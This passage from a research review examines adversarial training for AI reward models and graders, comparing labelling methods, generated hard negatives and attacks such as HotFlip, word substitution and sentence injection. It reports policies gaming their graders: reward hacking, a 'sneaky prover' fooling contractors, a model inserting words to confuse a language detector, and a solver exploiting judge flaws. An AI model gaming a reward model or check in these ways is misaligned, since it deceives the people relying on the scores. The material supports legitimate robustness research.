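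REFORM labels an answer good or bad according to which model wrote it, and keeps an answer labeled bad only if the reward model scores it too highly for a bad answer. As in the opening calculation, this selects for cases where the model trained on swapped preferences happened to write a good answer.

Pathmanathan and Huang also mention a cheaper option: skip training the writer and use the reward model to steer an ordinary language model towards good or bad answers. The labels would then depend on the grader being corrected. If the reward model overrates a kind of harmful answer, steering towards high scores would produce more of those answers, and they would be labelled good. Pathmanathan and Huang chose automatic labels because of the cost, and suggest that developers could have people label the answers that the search finds.

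*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, August 2026) uses the writers' roles differently. It starts with two copies of the same small Qwen model. One copy, the Challenger, learns to write tasks that the other, the Solver, does badly on. The Solver learns to write answers that a reward model, the Judge, scores highly. To retrain the Judge, the researchers have both copies answer the same task and label the Solver's answer as better, because only the Solver has practised answering. In a second kind of pair, the Challenger splits a task into parts, the Solver answers each part, and the Challenger combines the results. The researchers label this combined answer as better than the Solver's single attempt at the whole task.

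Chu and colleagues compared these labels with the verdicts of Claude Opus 4.8, showing it each pair in both orders and leaving out ties. It agreed with 87.9% of the role labels at first, but agreement fell to about 66% as the tasks got harder. The researchers attribute the fall to a smaller gap in quality, since both copies struggle with the hardest tasks. For the combined answers, agreement was only 21.1% in the first iteration, so nearly four in five of those labels were probably backwards. Agreement stayed below half for three iterations, then rose to between 70% and 80%.

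Even so, retraining the Judge helped. After ten iterations, the 4-billion-parameter Solver averaged 37.6 across the benchmarks, compared with 34.5 with a frozen Judge. Although the combined answers started badly, leaving them out lowered the average more (by 1.6 points) than leaving out the role pairs (1.0). This suggests a grader can tolerate quite a lot of label noise, at least when it keeps receiving new data.

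Selecting the pairs that the Judge appears to get wrong, which J-Zero doesn't do, would make the label noise far worse. For example, 66% of the labels might be right, and the Judge might rank 80% of pairs correctly, with mistakes unrelated to the labeling errors. The Judge would then disagree with a correct label on 13% of all pairs and with an incorrect one on 27%. If a developer kept only the pairs where the Judge and the label disagree, as adversarial self-generation does, two-thirds of them would have the wrong label.

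The role labels also depend indirectly on the Judge's scores, which Chu and colleagues want to avoid. No score enters a label directly, but the Solver learned to answer by maximising those scores. If it has learned to exploit a flaw in the Judge's grading, the answers that do so will count as the better ones in the next round of training, and the flaw will get worse. The agreement figures can't rule this out, because Claude might overrate some of the same answers.

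### Comparing an answer with a reference

Juneja and colleagues label APRM's steps with a program that compares each rewrite with the correct reference step. The program first checks that the rewrite is a plausible variant, which means it must be between half and twice as long as the reference step, similar in meaning by an automatic measure, and not identical. It then tests whether the two steps are algebraically and numerically equivalent. It also looks for illegal operations, theorems whose conditions don't hold, and inconsistent units, and compares the names, numbers and variables in the two steps.

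A rewrite can differ from the reference and still be correct. If the reference gives a probability as 2/3 and the rewrite gives it as 0.667, the numbers differ by more than the permitted 0.000001. For the £80 jacket with 25% off, the reference step might work out the £20 discount while the rewrite goes straight to the £60 price. Both steps are correct but not equivalent. The similarity checks would remove some rewrites like this, but others could end up in the training data labelled as errors.

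Errors that the program misses also affect the adversary. It loses a point whenever the program counts its step as correct, so it learns to avoid errors that the program can't recognise. This might be why the trained grader kept accepting misapplied theorems, a problem Juneja and colleagues attribute to the adversary's size. Their program is supposed to check theorem conditions, but they don't say how, and it's hard to see how it could do so reliably without a language model. If the check rarely works, a larger adversary won't help.

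There is some indirect evidence that the labels are decent overall. On part of PRM800K, the grader trained on these labels agreed with the human step labels more often than the other graders did.

SPC gets its labels from a solver that tries to finish the problem from each version of a step. This method ignores how the step is worded and accepts valid alternatives as long as the solver can finish from them. But if a correct though awkward step leaves the solver with a 30% chance of success, four attempts will all fail about a quarter of the time, and the step will count as wrong. The solver can also correct an error, which makes the error look harmless. SPC doesn't pass those steps to the critic as correct examples, so this causes no mislabeling, but they count as failures for the adversary, which therefore learns to write errors that derail this particular solver.

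### Formal solvers

Logic allows a much stricter comparison. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) trains a grader to check translations from ordinary language into formal logic. The formal version goes to Z3, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. Z3's answer is reliable for the conditions it receives, but the translation may have changed the meaning of the original text.

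If a shop offers free shipping on orders over £50, the correct condition is "total > 50", and a faulty translation might be "total ≥ 50". Both can be satisfied, so checking each one separately with Z3 doesn't distinguish them. Singh and colleagues therefore use Z3 to check, in both directions, whether any case satisfies one version but not the other. An order of exactly £50 satisfies only the faulty version, so the two are not equivalent.

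They use this test to make hard negatives. A program makes a small change to a reference translation, such as flipping a comparison, altering a constant or reversing an implication. The result becomes a negative only if it still runs, gets the same verdict as the reference and fails the equivalence test. The test filters out changes that leave the meaning intact, which would otherwise be correct answers labeled as wrong, so no person has to label the answers.

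The labels still depend on a single reference. A valid translation that names its variables differently may need converting before Z3 can compare it, and one that adds a reasonable condition missing from the reference will count as wrong. The cleaner labels also brought little visible benefit. Adding 732 of these negatives to 2,591 ordinary training examples raised the grader's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random correct translation above a random faulty one, from 0.956 to 0.961. This is a weak test of adversarial training because the grader was already good and the changes came from a fixed list rather than from an adversary searching for the grader's weaknesses.

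Formal labels are harder to get for problems written in ordinary language. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) uses Z3 to label individual steps of logic problems, which already have a formal structure. For school maths problems, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model must first write the formal statements, and it can translate the problem incorrectly. A model may also make the statement too weak. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) warns that models can satisfy a formal verifier by writing specifications that require almost nothing. For example, if a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass.

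### When running the code confirms the mistake

Running a program produces a label without anyone having to judge the answer, but the label can still be wrong if the model that wrote the program misunderstood the task. Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026) show this in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to misread "at most n" as "less than n". The model then wrote tasks, each with a one-sentence specification, a program meant to implement it and an input for the program. The program's output became the answer key. The same model attempted each task eight times, seeing only the specification and the input, and trained on the attempts that matched the key.

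Suppose the task is to count how many of 4, 7, 7 and 9 are at most 7. The correct answer is 3. The model's program counts the numbers less than 7 and prints 1, so the key lists 1 as the answer. The researchers audited 1,302 tasks of this kind and found the misreading in the key for every one. After three rounds, the model gave the right answer on at most 3% of attempts at test questions where the misreading matters. Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that this was almost inevitable, because they had taught the model to write the misreading into its programs.

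The experiment trains a policy, but the same key would mislead a grader. If an adversary offered the answer 1 and the grader accepted it, the program would label the answer correct and miss the hard negative. If the policy answered 3, the program would label that answer wrong, and the grader would learn to reject it.

A key from a different program worked much better. When the model from before the fine-tuning wrote the program for the same specification, the share of right answers in four runs rose to between 23% and 58% after three rounds. One run continued for six rounds and reached 88%.

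Execution also worked well on mistakes about Python itself. The original model tends to answer that Python rounds 54.5 to 55, but Python rounds a number halfway between two integers to the even one, in this case 54. On questions where this matters, the model gave the mistaken answer in about 61% of attempts before training and 4% after three rounds. These questions asked what a program prints, which can be settled by running it. Running a program can settle whether it does what someone asked for only if the check comes from somebody who understood the request correctly.

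The planted misreading makes the failure more complete than usual, but a similar failure happens without one. Chauhan and colleagues cite software-testing research in which tests that language models wrote after seeing the code caught 14% of its faults, compared with 25% for independently written tests.

In practice, it is hard to know which second model to trust. The researchers knew that their original model didn't have the planted misreading, so they regard its results as an upper limit on what a second program can achieve. They also planted another misreading, in which "the k-th smallest" counts from zero, and the original model made that mistake in 5% to 34% of its programs, depending on the run.

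A second program doesn't help if the task has changed. The researchers asked the fine-tuned model for tasks where the limit doesn't appear in the list. It wrote none in the 2,061 attempts that they could check. It often altered the specification instead, for example by adding that "the cap value itself does not count". The misreading is then correct, and any program that follows the altered specification will give the same answer. Adv-RM, REFORM, SPC and APRM avoid this problem by taking their questions from existing datasets, while J-Zero's Challenger writes its own.

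Training with correct labels sometimes failed to fix the model's errors. The model made the "k-th smallest" misreading so consistently that its attempts almost never matched the correct answer key, which left almost nothing to train on. In one run, six rounds reduced the misreading only from 100% to 96% of attempts. A critic trained by reinforcement learning could get stuck in the same way if it accepts a bad answer every time. A reward model trained on pairs would not, because the pairs it ranks wrongly produce the largest updates.

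Correcting the "at most" misreading also had a side effect. Nearly every training task had the limit in the list, so the correction nearly always meant counting one more value. On lists without the limit, where the misreading doesn't change the answer, the model increasingly counted the next number above the limit. In the run that lasted six rounds, the share of too-high answers on these lists rose from 7% to 46%. This was a small model in a small training loop, and effects varied a lot between runs, but the overcounting appeared in all four runs.

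### Which tasks have independent labels

The most independent labels rely on something that existed before the adversary started work, such as the known answer to a maths problem, tests that people wrote from a programming task's requirements, or a trusted reference for a formal translation. However, a known answer labels only the solution as a whole, and a solution can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Labels for single steps are less reliable because they also depend on a solver's ability or on how closely a step resembles the reference.

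Answers to questions about a document have partly independent labels. The rules in Hallucination Self-Play can catch an invented name or a missing answer, but they can't catch a response that answers the question correctly and misrepresents the rest of the document.

Essays, advice and most ordinary chat, where model graders matter most, have no independent automatic label. Adv-RM's second reward model and REFORM's swapped policy learned from preference data, often the same data as the grader, and J-Zero's Solver learned from the Judge.

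People could label the hard negatives for such tasks. Adv-RM adds only about 1,000 pairs per round, and REFORM adds at most about 4,300 to its smaller dataset. A team of annotators could check that many, though people couldn't judge every attempt an adversary makes in training.

Annotators would still have to be very accurate. If the grader accepts 5% of bad answers, they would have to wrongly flag fewer than one good answer in 200 to keep mislabelled hard negatives to 1% or less. The rate at which people disagree about open-ended answers is often far higher than that. People can also fall for the same tricks as the grader. The contractors in the pilot study by Kirchner and colleagues seem to have done so, although no one had trained the sneaky prover to fool people.

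## What a grader learns from generated negatives

Even with perfect labels, a grader may learn to recognise the adversary's style instead of its errors.

Suppose a grader trains on 1,000 correct proofs from textbooks and 1,000 wrong proofs from an adversary. All the adversary's proofs happen to contain the phrase "a routine check shows", but only 2% of the textbook proofs do. A grader that rejects every proof with that phrase gets 99% of the training data right without checking any steps.

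| Proofs | Correct proofs accepted | Wrong proofs accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data (textbook proofs correct, adversary's wrong) | 98% | 0% | 98 points |
| All written by the adversary | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| All written by a policy that uses the phrase 5% of the time | 95% | 95% | 0 points |

The control in the second row exposes the problem. The same adversary writes some correct proofs, and the developer checks whether the grader accepts them. Testing on held-out training data wouldn't expose the problem, because the phrase is just as informative there.

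Once the grader has learned the phrase, further training does little to teach it the errors, because pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin barely change its weights.

An adaptive adversary partly corrects this. Proofs with the phrase no longer get any reward, so the adversary learns to leave it out, provided that some of its proofs already do. But a training round that only removes a phrase teaches the grader nothing about mathematics, and the adversary's proofs may have other patterns that are harder to remove.

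### Whether graders notice who wrote an answer

In most of the methods so far, authorship predicts the label, because the adversary writes the bad answers and the good ones come from elsewhere. Bukharin and colleagues take the good answers from the starting policy, Juneja and colleagues from reference solutions, and Chen and colleagues from several other language models. The setup used by Kirchner and colleagues is closest to the control, since their helpful and sneaky provers share weights and the verifier receives solutions from both.

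Adversaries also produce correct answers by accident, when they try to write a bad answer and fail. These answers have the same author and purpose as the hard negatives, so they would make good training examples, but someone has to verify that they are correct.

Graders respond to both the authorship and the wording of an answer. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared reward models on answers from eight language models to 977 prompts and found a slight but statistically significant preference for text from the model each had started from. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic grading, cites an experiment in which a policy trained against a process reward model lost 43% of its reward gain when its answers were rephrased.

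In *TraceForge*, Wang (2026) trained a critic to tell a model family's real reasoning from a generator's imitations. When the critic was smaller than the generator, it learned shortcuts within a few hundred steps. It did well on held-out pairs but gave the generator nothing to learn from. Wang then used a critic at least as large as the generator, and stopped its initial training once it gave real reasoning a probability 0.2 higher than it gave the imitation.

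That critic was supposed to judge authenticity, not correctness, so style was a legitimate part of its task. Wang also gives no figures for the failed version. The advice about size doesn't apply well here either, since Kirchner and colleagues got their best results with verifiers much smaller than the prover. The more useful lesson is that a grader can do well on held-out answers from the same generator by relying on a shortcut.

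Training data may also contain a shortcut that the model doesn't use. *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (Xin, 2026) studied multiple-choice questions whose right options came from real documents and whose wrong options came from a language model. For a control version, Xin passed every option through the same paraphraser, then trained one small policy on each version. A classifier given only surface statistics could barely tell right options from wrong ones (AUROC 0.562, where 0.5 is guessing), and the policy trained on the original questions seemed to rely on authorship no more than the policy trained on the paraphrased ones.

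This is weak reassurance because each policy was trained once, for 60 steps, and both scored below the 25% expected from guessing on the paraphrased questions. The test for reliance on authorship measured whether an unparaphrased wrong option drew the policy away from the right answer. A model had written that option, so the test might not have detected a learned preference for human writing.

Xin's code questions are more informative. Their wrong options were mostly correct code with one small change, such as < in place of >, and the classifier could not pick them out. Making small edits to somebody else's correct answer therefore seems a good way to write wrong answers that don't reveal their author. Paraphrasing is riskier because it might repair the bug, so Xin only renamed variables and changed the formatting and comments.

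Learning the adversary's style can't explain all the gains from adversarial training, because the critics trained by Chen and colleagues and by Juneja and colleagues did better on human-labelled steps that their adversaries had not written. But some of the training may still have been wasted on learning that style.

### Generated negatives in text retrieval

The best evidence of serious harm comes from text retrieval. A retriever turns a query and each document into vectors (lists of numbers) and ranks documents by how similar their vectors are to the query's. It trains on a relevant document and several irrelevant ones for each query. Developers usually *mine* hard negatives by searching existing documents for ones that look relevant but aren't. *When Hard Negatives Hurt* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared mined negatives with ones a language model had written.

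Their training loss is

loss = −log [exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ))]

where s⁺ is the relevant document's similarity to the query, the sum runs over the similarities s⁻ of the negatives, and τ is a constant. With a single negative, this is the Bradley-Terry loss with scores divided by τ. With several, each negative's share of the bracket's denominator sets its weight in training.

The researchers gave each query 15 mined negatives and three generated ones. At first, a generated negative had about a third more weight than a mined one. Its weight then fell more than a thousandfold, to around 0.5% of a mined negative's, while the mined negatives stayed hard. The final retrievers got these scores on NDCG@10, a measure of how well the top ten results are ranked, with a maximum of 100:

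| Negatives used in training | mMARCO-zh | HotpotQA | NQ | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random documents | 66.5 | 54.5 | 76.7 | 53.6 |
| Mined | 68.8 | 55.9 | 77.2 | 56.8 |
| Generated | 0.0 | 6.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mined and generated | 69.3 | 55.4 | 74.3 | 53.2 |
| Mined and generated, with the remedy below | 71.8 | 57.2 | 78.2 | 59.0 |

Random documents are mostly easy to reject, but they were far better training negatives than generated ones alone. This is probably because the retriever trained on generated negatives learned to separate generated text from real documents, which is useless in a collection where every document is real.

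Zhang and colleagues used a separate model to group all the documents by similarity and see how different the generated ones were. About 24% of the generated negatives fell into clusters of their own, and no other type of document did. These isolated negatives were more often vague or off-topic, while better negatives tended to change a specific fact.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that the generated negatives pull training in the wrong direction. They report that the gradients from generated negatives grew from 0.91 to 1.42 times the size of those from mined negatives, while the generated negatives' weight fell sharply. This is hard to reconcile with the loss, which multiplies each negative's gradient by its weight, unless they measured the gradients before weighting. Still, adding generated negatives clearly lowered the scores on two of the four datasets.

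Their remedy, CausalNeg, changes both how the negatives are written and how they are used in training. A language model first lists the requirements a document must meet to be relevant to the query. If a query asks for the refund period for online orders in 2019, the document must be about refunds, online orders and 2019. The model then writes a document that breaks one requirement, for example by giving the 2017 period, and imitates sample documents from the collection. This cut the share of generated negatives in isolated clusters from 24% to 3%.

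Better writing wasn't enough. Trained only on the improved negatives, the retriever still scored close to zero on NQ and TriviaQA. CausalNeg therefore mixes them with mined negatives and adds a second loss:

extra loss = −H + (share of weight on generated negatives − 1/6)²

H is the entropy of the weights within the generated group, and 1/6 is that group's share of the 18 negatives. Zhang and colleagues say that the entropy term spreads the generated negatives across the range of similarity scores. But entropy is highest when all three generated negatives have the *same* score, so the second term, which keeps their total weight in proportion to their number, probably accounts for more of the loss's benefit. On TriviaQA, removing the extra loss lowered performance by 1.4 points, and going back to the original generated negatives lowered it by 1.9.

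Graders could easily have the same problem, since the losses are so similar. When Pathmanathan and Huang fine-tuned a reward model on adversarial pairs alone, its accuracy fell almost to chance, which is something like the retriever's collapse. But the retrieval results probably overstate the danger for graders. The retriever had only 0.6 billion parameters and encoded each document separately from the query, so it couldn't compare them in detail, whereas a grader processes the question and answer together. Most graders also compare one model's writing with another's, and the difference in style may be smaller than between a model's text and a real document. The generated negatives also did not adapt to the retriever, so nothing pushed the language model to drop its stylistic habits.

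### How many negatives to add

Bukharin and colleagues found that about 1,000 adversarial pairs worked best in their synthetic experiment, and that adding more made the policies worse. They suggest that the reward model overfits to the adversary's answers because those answers are not very diverse.

Low diversity among the adversarial pairs is a plausible explanation. If there are 10,000 ordinary pairs, adding 1,000 adversarial ones makes the adversarial share 9%, and adding 5,000 makes it a third. If most of those 5,000 contain the same trick, up to a third of the training data teaches that trick. But Bukharin and colleagues didn't test this by varying the diversity, and other explanations fit. Adding more adversarial pairs also adds more wrong labels and makes authorship a more useful clue to the label.

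CausalNeg shows that using more generated negatives can improve results when the negatives are varied and the training discourages shortcuts. On TriviaQA, increasing the number per query from three to ten raised the score from 59.0 to 60.7, although four and five did slightly worse than three. The best number therefore probably depends on the generator, and a developer would have to find it by testing.

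### Graders that become too strict

The usual tests can fail to show that a grader rejects good answers because of their style. Both Adv-RM and REFORM kept roughly the same accuracy on ordinary comparisons, but those comparisons contain few answers like the adversary's. They also measure only which of two answers scores higher, so they would not show whether a reward model had lowered all its scores.

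Chen and colleagues measure strictness most directly, because their critic accepts or rejects each step. On PRM800K, the critic rejected more correct steps after the first round of training, but after the second it rejected fewer than it had at the start. On DeltaBench, it only became more lenient. Adversarial training can therefore make a critic stricter for a while, but it doesn't always do so.

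A grader that accepts few wrong answers can still reject many correct ones. Gupta and Joshi report that AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers in a test with artificially corrupted solutions, but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. An average rejection rate can also hide large differences between easy and hard problems. Another grader in their survey rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% for the easiest quarter. A policy trained against that grader would have its correct answers rejected most often on the hardest problems, where it had the most to learn.

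If a grader's errors are random, they mainly slow the policy's learning. Gupta and Joshi show that the learning signal is proportional to the grader's discrimination, which is 58.8 points for AceMath-7B-RM. They cite a coding experiment in which discrimination was 30 points in two runs. The policy scored 16.0 when most of the errors were wrong rejections and 14.6 when most were wrong acceptances, compared with 20.8 when there were no errors. It can therefore be worth making a grader somewhat stricter to reduce wrong acceptances.

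Grader errors tied to style have a different effect, because a policy can change its style. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested an extreme case, a grader that rejected every answer in English. A policy based on Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at the task. Another, OLMo, learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector. In the proof example, the policy would stop writing "a routine check shows" and keep making the same errors in its proofs. But when a grader rejects every answer in a subject area, the policy can't learn anything there.

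### Replay, ordinary data and variety

Training on new negatives can make a grader forget old ones, so several methods *replay* errors from earlier rounds. Adv-RM keeps its earlier pairs when it retrains, and APRM mixes current and past negatives. Replay makes sense, but there is little evidence that it helps. Juneja and colleagues didn't test APRM without it, and Chen and colleagues' critic still got worse when they trained it on first-round data mixed with new errors that were mostly too easy.

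The case for mixing in ordinary data is stronger. In retrieval, adding mined negatives to generated ones raised the average score from 1.7 to 63.1. Correct examples also matter. The model that Chen and colleagues trained as a critic rejected 76% of correct steps on PRM800K before any training, and 32% after initial training on equal numbers of correct and wrong steps with written critiques. But even with ordinary data mixed in, authorship predicts the label unless some of the correct answers come from the adversary, or at least look as if they do.

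Rewarding an adversary for variety might keep it from repeating one trick. APRM does this with an entropy bonus, and removing the bonus lowered solver accuracy by about 4 points. This is decent evidence that the bonus helps, but it doesn't show that more varied errors are the reason. The grader gets the same bonus, and Juneja and colleagues don't measure how many kinds of error the adversary produced with and without it. An adversary can also raise its entropy by wording the same mistake in many ways.

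A developer could instead specify the kinds of error. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, for a benchmark that tests graders on the work of AI agents. They combined natural mistakes from several models with deliberate ones, including small edits to highly rated attempts, and used separate models to write and judge. They also selected pairs so that length and format would not give away the answer. They let categories differ in size, because forcing them to be equal tended to fill the rare ones with uninformative or artificial-looking negatives.

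Training data that covers the right errors may still not be enough. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), the artificial errors in the training data included nearly all the mistakes a model made naturally in multiplication, yet the model did not learn to correct its own work, which is harder than grading someone else's.

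## Does the robustness extend to errors the grader was not trained on?

An adversary writes only a small sample of the bad answers that a policy could produce. The fourth premise is that retraining the grader on this sample also protects it against other errors. Researchers often report that a retrained grader "generalises", but they use the word for several different results.

Suppose a developer retrains a grader on wrong answers about discounts that end by confirming their own arithmetic. The developer could then run any of these tests:

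- New prompts, same attack: the old adversary tries the same trick on questions about train fares.
- Same attack, rerun: a new adversary trains against the repaired grader and looks for whatever works now.
- Different attack: somebody searches in another way, for example by swapping words in a wrong answer until the grader accepts it.
- New subject: the grader marks chemistry problems or medical advice.
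- Policy training: a policy maximises the repaired grader's score, and people or other graders check whether its answers improve.

Passing one of these tests doesn't guarantee passing another. A repaired grader might train a better policy and still accept almost any wrong answer after enough word swaps.

| Study | New prompts, same attack | Same attack, rerun | Different attack or natural errors | New subject | Policy training |
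|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bukharin and colleagues (Adv-RM) | Yes | Yes, over two rounds | No | No | Yes |
| Pathmanathan and Huang (REFORM) | Not reported | Not reported | Four hand-chosen alterations | No | Yes, but stopped early |
| Chen and colleagues (SPC) | Partly | No | Natural errors in maths | Not separately | No |
| Juneja and colleagues (APRM) | Not reported | Only during training | Natural errors in maths | Science | Yes |
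| Tamber and colleagues (described below) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not separately | Yes |

For SPC, the answer is "partly". Its second-round adversary, which had learned from games against the original critic, fooled the updated critic less often. But nobody then trained that adversary against the updated critic to see whether it could regain its earlier success rate.

The results on new subjects are mildly encouraging, since APRM was trained on competition maths and still helped solvers with university science. But different subjects can share errors, such as a dropped minus sign in algebra or physics, so a grader could improve at both without learning to catch any types of error its adversary hadn't produced.

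### Attacks that edit an answer

The most systematic test of different attacks is by Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*. They trained reward models in several ways and tested each one against every attack in their collection. They did the same with retrievers and with rerankers, which read a query and a document together and score how well they match. Their main reward model was a 3-billion-parameter Llama.

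Three of the attacks take an answer that people rejected and edit it until it outscores the answer people preferred:

- Random edits insert, delete or swap characters, and duplicate, delete or swap words.
- HotFlip uses the reward model's gradients to estimate which token replacements would raise the score most, so the attacker needs the model's weights.
- Word substitution asks another language model, ModernBERT, for replacement words that fit the context.

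Another attack, sentence injection, puts an unrelated sentence into the preferred answer. It succeeds if the score goes up at all.

For the three editing attacks, the search keeps the 16 highest-scoring versions of an answer, makes 16 variants of each, and scores all 256. It repeats this for up to 512 steps, so it can try about 131,000 versions of a single rejected answer. Tamber and colleagues ran it on 300 rejected answers to 100 prompts, using only prompts where every model they compared had started with the right ranking.

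The edited answers need no new labels, because damaging a rejected answer seldom makes it better than the preferred one. Word substitution is a partial exception, because it can correct a mistake. If a jacket costs £60 and the rejected answer says £50, substituting "£60" corrects the price, and the grader would be right to raise the score. Some of that attack's successes may be such corrections, but probably few, since the average attack swapped dozens of words.

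### Five ways of training, and a combination

Three of the training methods use random edits, HotFlip swaps or injected sentences. Each makes one change to an answer in the training data and adds a penalty if the change raises the score:

penalty = w × max(0, score of edited answer − score of original)²

If the original scores 1.0 and the edited version 1.4, the penalty is 0.16w, where the weight w controls the strength of the training. If the edited version scores 0.6, there is no penalty. The reward model therefore only has to learn that an edit shouldn't raise the score, not how bad the edit is.

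Another method, projected gradient descent (PGD), slightly shifts the vectors that represent the tokens, without changing the words. It shifts them in the direction that most increases the training loss and trains the model to rank the answers correctly anyway. The last method has a language model paraphrase each answer and trains the reward model to give both versions similar scores. Paraphrasing helped little, so the combined method uses the other four.

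These are the attack success rates against the 3-billion-parameter reward model at medium training strength. The average number of edits is in brackets, with each failed attack counted as 512 edits.

| Training | Random edits | HotFlip | Word substitution | Sentence injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) | 2.33% |
| Random edits | 67.0% (256) | 88.0% (176) | 96.0% (71) | 1.79% |
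| HotFlip | 73.7% (226) | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76) | 2.04% |
| PGD | 89.0% (148) | 92.7% (123) | 98.0% (66) | 1.99% |
| Sentence injection | 85.0% (163) | 92.0% (142) | 97.7% (74) | 0.03% |
| Paraphrasing | 92.7% (128) | 94.0% (118) | 98.7% (61) | 2.23% |
| Combined | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) | 0.03% |

No model was trained on word substitution, so that column is the best test of the fourth premise. Combined training cut the success of random edits from 93.3% to 62.7% and of HotFlip from 95.3% to 64.7%, but it cut the success of word substitution only from 99.3% to 97.0%, or from 298 to 291 of 300 rejected answers.

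Robustness did carry over well between some attacks. After stronger training on HotFlip alone, random edits succeeded only 30.3% of the time, about as rarely as after equally strong training on random edits (29.7%). Word substitution still succeeded 89.7% of the time against the HotFlip-trained model. That is the lowest word-substitution figure reported for any of the trained reward models, so these methods can do better than the 97.0% after combined training.

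One explanation is that random edits and HotFlip both produce garbled text, and a reward model that learns not to reward one kind of garbling will also resist another. Word substitution produces text that reads more like ordinary writing. In one example against a retriever, 113 swaps turned part of a passage about trees into text claiming that "rats rapidly begin craving coffee". The altered passage then ranked first for a query about whether caffeine is a narcotic. Its sentences make no sense, but a model that had learned to penalize only broken spelling and stray tokens would barely penalize them. Tamber and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

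Training against one attack sometimes made another easier. For rerankers, injection training cut the success rate of sentence injection from 21.1% to 0.2%, but it raised HotFlip's success rate from 97.9% to 100% and reduced the number of edits HotFlip needed. Training rerankers on random edits made sentence injection slightly more successful. Injection training worked better for reward models, giving them some protection against all three editing attacks.

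The low success rates for sentence injection can't be compared with the others because they are averages over randomly chosen sentences, not the results of a search. If each attempt succeeds 2.33% of the time and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 100 sentences has a 90% chance of at least one success. At 0.03%, the chance is 3%. Attempts on the same answer are unlikely to be independent, so the real chances are probably lower, but injection training evidently fixed a larger weakness than the averages suggest.

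Ordinary training data may protect against unfamiliar attacks too. Tamber and colleagues also attacked three reward models from the Skywork series, which were trained on 26 million preference pairs and, as far as they know, had no adversarial training. Word substitution succeeded 89.7% of the time against the 3-billion-parameter version and needed 180 edits on average. That model resisted the attack better than the one with combined training, though the two experiments may not have used the same prompts. Size doesn't explain the result, because the 8-billion-parameter version did worse. A developer who can get far more preference data should probably compare that option with adversarial training.

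### Why the number of edits matters

After combined training, the held-out attack, word substitution, still nearly always worked, but the average number of edits rose from 48.6 to 83.1. Among successful attacks, the average rose from about 45 to about 70. The attack had become harder, which the success rate alone barely shows.

Neither the average number of edits nor the attack success rate is enough on its own. Suppose half of all attacks on one grader fail and the rest succeed after five edits. If each failed attack counts as 512 edits, the average is about 259. A second grader for which every attack succeeds after 259 edits has the same average, but a policy could easily find by chance the errors that are five edits away and might never find the ones that are 259 away. The success rate, in turn, doesn't show how much work an attack takes. It is 100% both for a grader that always fails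 after 50 edits and for one that always fails after 500, although the second takes ten times as many edits to attack.

The size of the search also affects which grader looks safe. Tamber and colleagues attacked a retriever that had trained heavily on random edits, first with a search that could try a sixteenth as many versions and then with the full one:

| Retriever | Success with the smaller search | Success with the full search |
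|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.2% | 99.7% |
| Strong training on random edits | 9.3% | 78.0% |

Someone who ran only the smaller search would have concluded that training had nearly eliminated the weakness. Other claims that an attack no longer works could also rest on too small a search, including the one that led Bukharin and colleagues to stop after two rounds.

Tamber and colleagues' attacks edit existing answers, whereas Adv-RM's adversary learns to write whole answers. An edit can damage or embellish a sentence, but it is unlikely to build a persuasive argument for a false conclusion. The study therefore shows how robustness to one kind of edit transfers to other kinds, but gives only indirect evidence about a grader retrained on answers that an adversary wrote. Tamber and colleagues point out that Bukharin and colleagues never tested Adv-RM against standard text attacks, so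 the reverse comparison is also missing. Adversaries that write ordinary language also leave some kinds of text unexplored. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, found that leading reward models can score unreadable text above good answers.

### A better policy from a grader that still fails

Tamber and colleagues next used 8-billion-parameter reward models to train a policy of the same size, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They compared ordinary and combined adversarial training of the reward model, using two strengths of drift penalty. Gemini 3 Flash judged the policies' answers to 1,774 prompts from two chat benchmarks, with each pair of answers presented in both orders.

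With the weaker drift penalty, the policy from the adversarially trained reward model won 46.3% of comparisons against the policy from the ordinary reward model and lost 42.6%, with the rest tied. With the stronger penalty, it won 46.1% and lost 39.9%. Both differences are statistically significant but small. On the judge's scale of −2 to 2, the average advantage was 0.07 with the weaker penalty and 0.10 with the stronger one. Most of the improvement over the starting model did not require adversarial training, since the ordinary reward model's policy beat the starting model by an average of 0.29 or 0.21, depending on the penalty.

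Part of the advantage could come from better ordinary accuracy, which rose from 66.9% to 67.8% after combined training at medium strength. At high strength, accuracy was almost unchanged at 67.1%, but the resulting policy still beat the ordinary reward model's policy by 46.5% to 42.5% with the weaker penalty. Robustness therefore probably accounts for some of the advantage.

Policies trained against the more robust reward models also drifted less from the starting model under the same penalty. Tamber and colleagues interpret this as less reward hacking. That's plausible, because training pushes a policy away from the starting model less when unusual text no longer earns extra reward. But they judged only the final policies, so the experiment doesn't show whether the policy trained against the ordinary reward model had been better earlier in training. The judge was also a language model, which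 might share some of the reward models' errors.

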